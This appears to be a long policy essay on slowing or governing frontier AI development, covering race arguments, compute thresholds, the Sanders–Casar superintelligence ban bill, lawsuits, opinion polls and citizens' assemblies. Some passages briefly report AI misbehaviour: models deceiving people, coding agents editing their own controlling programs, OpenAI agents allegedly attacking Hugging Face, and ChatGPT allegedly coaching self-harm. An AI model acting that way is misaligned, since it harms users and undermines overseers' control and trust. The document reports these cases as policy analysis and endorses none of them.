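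The effect of imitation is harder to judge, because rivals learn from whatever the careful developer publishes and attract investors by pointing to its success. With that help, a rival might build the system in two years instead of five. The careful developer's case for going ahead also depends on the rival being worse, and if five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

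Such judgments can be unreliable, as the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project by doing so. He later left the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

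Believing the argument can also start the race. In the assurance game, A holds back only if it thinks B is at least 37% likely to do the same. If A's leaders keep saying that B will certainly race, B's leaders will expect A to race and prepare to race too. A will then take those preparations as proof that it was right. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace complains that people dismiss slowing down before thinking about it, when their first guess should be that it is probably worth trying.

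Every company that enters for this reason also becomes a rival that others can cite as a reason to enter. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then set out to build such an AI himself. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, rejects the idea of getting AI into the right hands because he thinks struggles over limited resources can make any person or company grandiose and self-protective. If so, a developer that starts out safer than its rivals may no longer be safer by the time it wins the race.

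Some philosophers would object even if the developer had all its facts right. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought it mattered that George would be doing work he deeply opposed, whatever his replacement would do. A defender of taking part can answer that George's clean conscience does not help the victims of the other chemist's weapons, but that answer works only if George slows the work down. A frontier developer that competes to stay ahead speeds it up. Its best defence is that it makes its rivals more careful, as Amodei claims in his argument for a "race to the top".

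### What slowing down can cost

Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or slow AI development when safety requires it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by several years. He writes that people who admit survival might require restraint but refuse to prepare for it are in effect saying that, where restraint is required, "our plan is to die". He still takes the downsides of restraint seriously.

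A company can slow down on its own in two ways. It can use its lead over competitors to take time for safety work, but only until they catch up, and getting far enough ahead may require racing first. Or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. It could then put more resources into safety research that everyone can use, but less careful developers would control the frontier.

Rivals with less computing power could catch up quickly if a leader paused. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that trend continued, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the top of Barnett's range, where efficiency improves sixtyfold in a year, the first rival would need less than seven months. A pause might slow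 this progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but AI that automates research might speed it up.

Collective restraint avoids some of these problems. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about achieving it within one country, and more pessimistic about achieving it between rival states. A national government can penalise every company that races, which is what escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires. The government also doesn't need to control the technology itself. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete.

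A state that slows down could lose the lead to an authoritarian rival, as defenders of racing warn. Even a shared system for approving new models might have this effect. The United States might have to reveal its methods to international evaluators to show that its next model was safe, and Chinese intelligence might obtain them. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who ignore this danger, since an authoritarian state with a decisive lead in AI might hold power permanently.

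He worries most that restraint would concentrate power. Because no neutral authority governs both the United States and China, states might merge their work into a single project, or one country might use overwhelming military strength to stop the others. Whoever controlled the project or the military could abuse that power. Racing can also concentrate power in the winning company or government. A slower pace might give societies time to build better checks.

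Because of these drawbacks, Carlsmith favours restraint for a few years over a halt lasting decades. He also accepts that the drawbacks could at some point outweigh the benefits of waiting, even if a significant risk of misaligned AI remained. This is a reasonable position for someone who thinks a few years of research could make AI much safer. Someone who expects superintelligence to stay uncontrollable would accept much more concentrated power to prevent it from being built, and would need to explain how anyone could later take that power back.

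## Decisions by legislatures, regulators and courts

A national government can make every developer in its territory slow down at once, which no single company can do. Its main tools are disclosure duties, licensing, compute thresholds, liability, prohibition and public funding of research. Some of these affect only how carefully a company builds what it already planned to build. Others can change the direction of AI development by delaying a kind of system or preventing it from being built.

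### What each tool asks of an official

A disclosure duty is the easiest rule to apply because officials do not have to judge how dangerous a model is. Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and officials check that they have done so truthfully. Officials have no power to stop a model, however, so the duty's effect depends on whether investors, journalists or legislators act on what they read.

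Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. A similar rule for medicines succeeded in 1960, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate. The company had to show that the drug was safe, so Kelsey could delay it without proving that it was dangerous. Doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects only the following year.

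But Kelsey was reviewing a finished pill. An official who licenses training has to judge a model that does not exist yet. Licensing only its release may be too late, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. Licensing officials also have a stronger incentive to delay than to approve, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died waiting for a treatment they delayed.

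S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, proposes a milder requirement than licensing. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Congress Docket gives. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for developers who refuse. Anthropic raised enough in its stock market listing to pay the minimum fine for more than 220 years, so the fine would have to be far higher to deter a large developer. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate has not debated the bill on the floor.

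Compute thresholds, like the one in S. 2938, decide which models a rule covers. For a standard language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Doubling the weights doubles this to about 1.8 × 10^25. An inspector can check such figures against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

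The threshold's main advantage is that an official can apply it before training starts. But it measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to reason about each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

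Courts can apply liability law without forecasting harm, because they decide who caused it and what they owe after something goes wrong. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful, but this incentive fails when the harm is larger than anything a company could pay. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to lose only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. However, according to a court complaint reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident.

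Public funding is the only one of these tools that directly speeds anything up, so a government that wants defences to arrive first will need it. Officials have to pick important research that companies would not have done anyway, because private spending on AI runs to hundreds of billions of dollars and a public programme will find it hard to shift the balance except in neglected areas. The money could come from a sovereign wealth fund that Sanders proposed in June, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

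Prohibition depends on officials being able to recognise the banned thing. They would have little trouble with a cloned child. Superintelligence is harder.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary pause that covers far weaker systems.

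The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one they had not yet released. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover systems well below the frontier. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a model already on sale to fix a safety fault.

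According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

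The length of the pause therefore depends on the president, who would nominate the department's leaders. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A president with his views could end the pause quickly by appointing officials who would write weak rules, while one who disliked AI could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

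Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Dissolution would deter a rich company much better than a daily fine, but it also makes the wording of the ban very important.

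### Could anyone apply the definition?

The bill defines superintelligence as any system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had already narrowed the first part of their definition. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the sponsors' first definition arguably covered a product already on the market. It is much less clear whether the version they introduced three weeks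 later covers Astra.

Suppose an official tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 80 of them and the best specialist at 30. The model is a superintelligence, and its makers may go to prison, if "human" means the average adult, but it is legal if "human" means the best specialist. The result also depends on how the official divides up mental work, because a list with twenty branches of mathematics and one entry for nursing would favour a different kind of model from a list with the reverse.

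Nobody can test the second part directly, since that would mean letting a system try to disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer the answer from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and weapons design. The answer would also change with the world's defences. A system that could seize control of badly protected computers might no longer legally count as a superintelligence once their owners installed better security.

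The definition still works for extreme cases. A chatbot from 2023 is clearly legal, and a system that outperformed every expert at nearly everything would clearly be illegal. But developers will approach the line gradually, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The recklessness requirement helps somewhat because prosecutors would have to show that the accused knowingly ran a serious risk. Congress could make the law clearer by requiring the department to publish the list of domains and the human standard in advance. But officials would then decide what counts as superintelligence, and companies would train their models to stay just below the published standard.

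A separate clause may matter more in practice than the bill's definition of superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Officials can test for these much more easily than for superintelligence, but some of them are already common. Today's models can deceive people, and coding agents can often edit the program that runs them. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. If the clause is a ban, it may apply to existing products whether or not they meet the definition of superintelligence.

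### What the new Congress could do

By early December both bills were still in committee, the House version in Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version in Commerce, Science, and Transportation. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects have improved because the November elections gave Democrats control of Congress (HeadTopics, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original supporters, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

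Passing them would still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto from Trump. In September the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A more modest law, perhaps one along the lines of Amodei's five principles, may therefore have a better chance. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

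### The administration's voluntary course

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and directs agencies to protect government computer systems against such attacks. The order also created a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

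The order influences direction in one way, by putting public effort into cyber defence, which follows the protective half of Bostrom's advice on differential development. It leaves frontier development alone, so companies still decide how fast to go and what to build.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no law enforces it. A company that broke it would be embarrassed, and might face a claim for misleading investors if it had told them it was complying. The accord can improve companies' conduct, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI or how capable their systems become.

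### State laws and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek up to $1 million per violation. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports.

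New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state some control over the direction of AI development. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law. Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI. For example, it forbids AI to provide therapy on its own and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. Such laws protect patients and job applicants without affecting which models companies train.

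Even these laws face opposition from Washington. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze" the industry and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but Congress could override them, and if it did so with a weak federal law, Californians might have less protection than they do now.

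The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the same threshold, but crossing it would trigger a halt instead of tests.

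The European Commission can bar a dangerous model from a very large market, which makes the model less profitable and may discourage a company from building it. But the EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so an American laboratory could still train a model in Texas and use it only to build the next one.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Direction or conduct |
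|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee; lapses in January | Direction |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Funds and organises defence; leaves the frontier to companies |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Conduct |
| California and New York laws | In force; takes effect in January | Conduct |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August | Mostly conduct, with power to block a model from the market |

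### A lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. They asked the court to forbid each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its own best current model, a limit Congress had not imposed. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had declined to endorse Sanders's ban seven weeks earlier.

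The plaintiffs rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unfair competition and lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. In their complaint, they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's policies on safe frontier AI and on unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

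The court first has to decide whether the nonprofits may sue. Section 17200 requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one may succeed.

If it does, the court could rule on past events, such as whether OpenAI broke the law when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It could order companies to isolate their tests better. Judges routinely make such decisions, and this remedy would fit the violation.

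A freeze would be harder to obtain. The plaintiffs have to show that serious harm is likely, and their best evidence comes from the companies. For example, Amodei, the chief executive of one defendant, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. The companies can reply that this is an opinion about the whole future of AI and does not show that the next model is dangerous.

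The order would also need a measure of capability clear enough for a judge to punish a company that exceeded the limit, and nobody has one that works for all five defendants. Holding each defendant at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage over the other four. Because the order would bind only the defendants, Chinese developers and American startups could catch up and overtake them all.

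Courts can stop a particular danger from AI, but they are poorly placed to choose a path for the whole technology. They cannot set up a licensing agency or negotiate with China, and California judges may decline a case that would require them to make complicated economic policy. OpenAI made a broader version of this argument after a Hawaii resident sued it in 2025. According to the plaintiff's article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company said that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. He answered that neither had done anything. Their inaction does not give judges the powers of a legislature, but courts have long applied nuisance law to new industries without waiting for a statute.

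Litigation is also slow. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes how the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its alleged monopoly in 2020 and lost in 2025, partly because the market had changed by then. At that pace, the California case would end in late 2031. A preliminary injunction could come much sooner, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to halt a huge industry before trial. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that nothing changes for now for people who use the products.

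States are trying similar tactics. Florida sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values, but there is no accepted test for that. OpenAI responded to Florida that policy should apply to the entire industry and "not just one company". This is correct, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so.

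### Who controls the regulator?

Opponents of all these tools warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new airlines to the main national routes between 1938 and 1978.

Safety rules for AI could have the same effect by accident. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million per model, they add 10% to training costs for a startup that spends $100 million on training, but only 0.1% for a company that spends $10 billion. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as California largely does. This adds little risk as long as only rich companies can build the most dangerous models, but it becomes a loophole as training gets cheaper.

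The charge is less convincing against a ban on superintelligence, which would take away the product the largest companies hope to sell. But the pause in the same bill would help them in one respect, because they could keep selling the models they had already released, while a competitor could not train a model to match them if doing so took more than 10^25 operations.

An agency can also lose its independence without anyone lobbying it, because the industry knows more than it does. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have the same problem, since most of the experts and nearly all the evidence are inside the companies. It would help to pay inspectors high salaries, give them access similar to that of employees, and move them between companies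 before they grow too close to one.

Le Pogam's complaint that nobody aligns the regulator applies to more than industry influence, because an agency that resists the industry may still obey a president. A department that could revoke charters and dissolve companies could threaten developers with far worse than the supply chain label the government gave Anthropic. Congress could require the department to publish its reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and divide its powers among several officials. Each of these protections would also slow the department, which matters if a dangerous model is weeks from completion.

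Defenders of regulation can answer that nobody ensures that chief executives serve the public interest either, and that voters can replace a government but not the head of OpenAI. That is true, but it supports giving power to elected governments only while elections remain free. Legislators also face a difficult trade-off in deciding how much power to give regulators. A corrupt official who only collects safety reports can do little worse than overlook a lie, while one who grants charters can ruin an honest company or approve a dangerous model. But an official who only collects reports cannot stop a company that builds a dangerous model.

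## Asking the public: polls, votes and citizens' assemblies

Voters can replace the officials who regulate AI, but an election seldom shows what voters want those officials to do about it. Opinion polls measure this more directly. In the main American polls of 2026, at least half of respondents said AI was moving too fast.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that asked 5,119 adults a similar question. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow.

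The two surveys look almost identical, but Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was developing too quickly. Other polls put the share between about half and 71%. The low figure is from a September poll of registered voters described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), and the high one is from a May YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

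People who think AI is moving too fast may not share Amodei's reasons. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A truck driver who expects a machine to replace him gains little from a 90-day wait between models, so a majority can favor slowing down without a majority favoring any particular way of doing it.

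### How the wording changes the answer

Polls that propose a pause or a ban usually find that about two thirds of people support it. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% in favour and 16% opposed among 1,509 adults. The question began with the statement that "some experts" had proposed a pause until stronger regulations were in place. It did not mention any experts who disagreed or any drawbacks of waiting.

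Campaigners have found similar support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in the weeks before it published its call to prohibit superintelligence. It reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted developers to go as quickly as possible. In September 2026 the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and 68% backed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

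Support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose something milder. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, is the best evidence of this because it asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies, two at a time. One was a ban on any AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Another was a set of standards requiring companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The institute favours oversight, but it published its questions in full.

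| Choice offered | Share for the first | Share for the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. The same voters agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which sounds much like a conditional ban. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the standards offered as an alternative to the ban also required human control. But people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they have no alternative to weigh it against.

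The China argument has a similar effect. In 2023 YouGov put it to 1,118 Americans in five different ways, and Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected it every time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too.

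Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. The AI Policy Institute found that older people were the most concerned about AI and people under 35 the least, while the Los Angeles Times reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The surveys differed in both their questions and their samples. The institute used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and these can be unreliable for young adults. In a 2022 experiment, 12% of people under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

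These polls are good evidence that most Americans want binding rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this conclusion, reporting that 68% of 1,320 randomly recruited respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The polls are weak evidence about whether Americans prefer pacing, a pause or a ban, because few surveys let people compare all the paths and none requires them to live with the drawbacks of their choices.

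### An issue few people vote on

The wording matters so much partly because most people have not thought much about the question. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people in January which issues mattered to them, AI came 29th out of 39, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In the September poll that Gold describes, AI came last of 13 issues.

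Politicians can therefore ignore a large majority on AI without losing many votes. If 64% of voters want AI to slow down but nearly all of them choose a candidate for other reasons, a small group that votes or donates based on AI alone may have more influence. This could change quickly, since 74% of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

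Answers about who should be in charge of AI also depend on the alternatives offered. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found voters divided over whether Congress or the technology industry should steer AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% preferred standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. The voters in Gold's article thought the American public should decide the future of AI instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. But few people would choose billionaires over the public, and that poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress.

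### Voting on data centres

In November 2026 some Americans voted on an AI-related issue, data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local measures, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

These votes were about who bears the local burdens of data centres. A resident can use a chatbot every day and still not want its servers next door, and a town that refuses a data centre may only move it to another town. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports another survey in which 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their own area and 21% supported them, but this is weak evidence of whether they want superintelligence.

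Distrust of AI may still have played some part. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if it came with safety rules and worker protections. So about a fifth of voters seem to object more to the AI run in the data centre than to the building itself. If enough towns refuse data centres, they will also slow AI development, even though none of them voted on whether to do that.

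### How a citizens' assembly works

A poll records what people think before they have heard much evidence. A citizens' assembly tries to find out what a cross-section of the public would think afterwards. It usually has six steps:

1. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, for example by post.
2. They draw the members by lot from those who accept, and balance the group by age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion.
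3. Members hear evidence from experts, campaigners and people the decision would affect, and can ask for further witnesses.
4. They discuss it in small groups, with trained facilitators who stop the most confident people from dominating.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them.
6. The government or company that commissioned the assembly replies in public, saying what it will do and why.

Organisers need to balance the membership of an assembly because volunteers are not typical of the public. Suppose 600 people accept an invitation and 60% of them are graduates, in a country where 35% of adults are. To fill 100 seats, organisers draw 35 names from the 360 graduates and 65 from the 240 others. Each graduate then has about a 10% chance of a seat, and everyone else about 27%. An assembly on AI should probably also reserve about 64 seats for people who think AI is developing too fast,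 or critics could say that the organisers had fixed the result.

Even a fair lottery can misrepresent a closely divided public. If 55% of the public would support a proposal, a random group of 100 would fail to give it a majority about 18% of the time. Assemblies are therefore better at producing well-considered proposals than at settling close votes, and some governments have left the final decision to a referendum. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens about abortion in 2016. After five weekends on the subject, the members recommended ending the constitutional ban, and about two thirds of voters chose to end it in a 2018 referendum.

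Assemblies most often fail at the last step. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals unfiltered. He later rejected some of them, and his government weakened others.

The third step would be harder for an assembly on superintelligence. Irish members could learn what doctors and lawyers agreed on, but experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 100, so whoever chose the witnesses would have great influence. AI companies also hold much of the best evidence, so members would need at least the access that METR has and a right to publish their conclusions.

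### What companies have asked the public

AI companies began to consult the public in 2023. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave grants to ten teams to test ways of collecting people's views on how AI models should behave. The methods ranged from deliberative polling, in which a random sample discusses an issue before answering, to letting communities search for a model's faults. The Odyssean Institute, a critic of such programmes, points out in a post that the teams could only advise. OpenAI later consulted more than 1,000 people in several countries about its rules for model behaviour, and in 2025 it changed some of the rules.

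Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 participants wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's statements. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. Anthropic also used one of the clauses in training a model that it released.

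Meta held a Community Forum in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should advise people and treat their users. The Collective Intelligence Project has since asked people in dozens of countries about AI in online rounds called Global Dialogues. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss the role AI should have in society.

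The exercises that gave people time to learn and argue have mostly dealt with easier questions. In theirs, the companies asked how models should behave, but not whether they should build more capable ones. The Belgian question was broader, but Belgium has no frontier developer to restrain. Pollsters have asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, but in surveys that take a few minutes.

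### How much power changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging these exercises, called the Democracy Levels. It measures how much of a decision a company or government has given up to a democratic process:

- At level 0 it decides alone.
- At level 1 it asks for advice when it likes, on a question it has chosen, and interprets the answer as it likes.
- At level 2 the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
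- At level 3 the decision is binding.
- At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, so nobody can avoid a decision by not asking.
- At level 5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

In the table below, Ovadya and colleagues graded the Anthropic and Meta exercises, and the other grades follow from their definitions.

| Process | Question | Level |
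|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants | How models should behave | 1 at most |
| Collective Constitutional AI | What principles a chatbot should follow | Arguably 1 |
| Meta's Community Forum | How chatbots should treat users | 1 |
| Belgian citizens' panel | What role AI should have in society | 1 |
| A binding local ballot measure | Whether to restrict data centres | 3 or higher |

The process that gave voters the most power covered only a narrow local question. None of the processes on this list gave the public binding power over what a frontier developer builds.

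Meta has shown that a company can bind itself by letting its Oversight Board make the final decision on whether individual posts stay on its platforms. Ovadya and colleagues place this arrangement at level 4. But the board does not represent the public, and its advice on wider policy is not binding. A decision about a single post also costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a model can cost a developer billions of dollars.

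A higher level is not always better, because a binding process commits everyone to a bad decision if its members are badly informed or unrepresentative. The framework therefore also grades the quality of the process, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public knows about and trusts the arrangement. A consultation on frontier AI would currently probably do worst on whether the company can bind itself. Anthropic could promise to obey an assembly, but it has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

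### Borrowed legitimacy

Critics say that advisory exercises make companies look democratic without requiring them to give up any power. The Odyssean Institute describes OpenAI's grants as closer to "market research masquerading as a public good", because the results were not connected to the company's release decisions. It also doubts that participants in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI knew enough about language models, citing proposals such as "AI should be more convenient". The institute has its own method for consulting the public, which gives it a reason to criticize others, but anyone can check that neither company promised to follow the results.

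The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the institute quotes, rejects even improved versions of these exercises. He thinks they use a lot of resources, take too narrow a view of what matters morally, and are the wrong response to the problem. He would rather bring more democracy to the government bodies that already have authority. This has the advantage that a regulator can bind every company, while a consultation binds at most the company that holds it.

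Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are slow, that developers are closer to the facts, and that no regulator has authority in all the countries AI reaches. They see advisory exercises as practice, because organisations that attempt too much at once can discredit the whole idea. They also argue that grading each process makes inflated claims easier to expose. Some of them work for organisations that run or promote public consultations, and two worked at Meta, but Meta's own forums fare badly under the framework.

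A company can reasonably defend its first exercise as practice, but that defence weakens each time the company repeats it without giving up more power. Anthropic's 2023 consultation was arguably at level 1, and so was OpenAI's in 2025. A company could answer the critics by moving one important decision up to level 2, for example by publishing in advance the only grounds on which it would overrule an assembly about releasing a model. Until then, it can fairly say it has listened to the public, but not that the public has agreed to what it is building.

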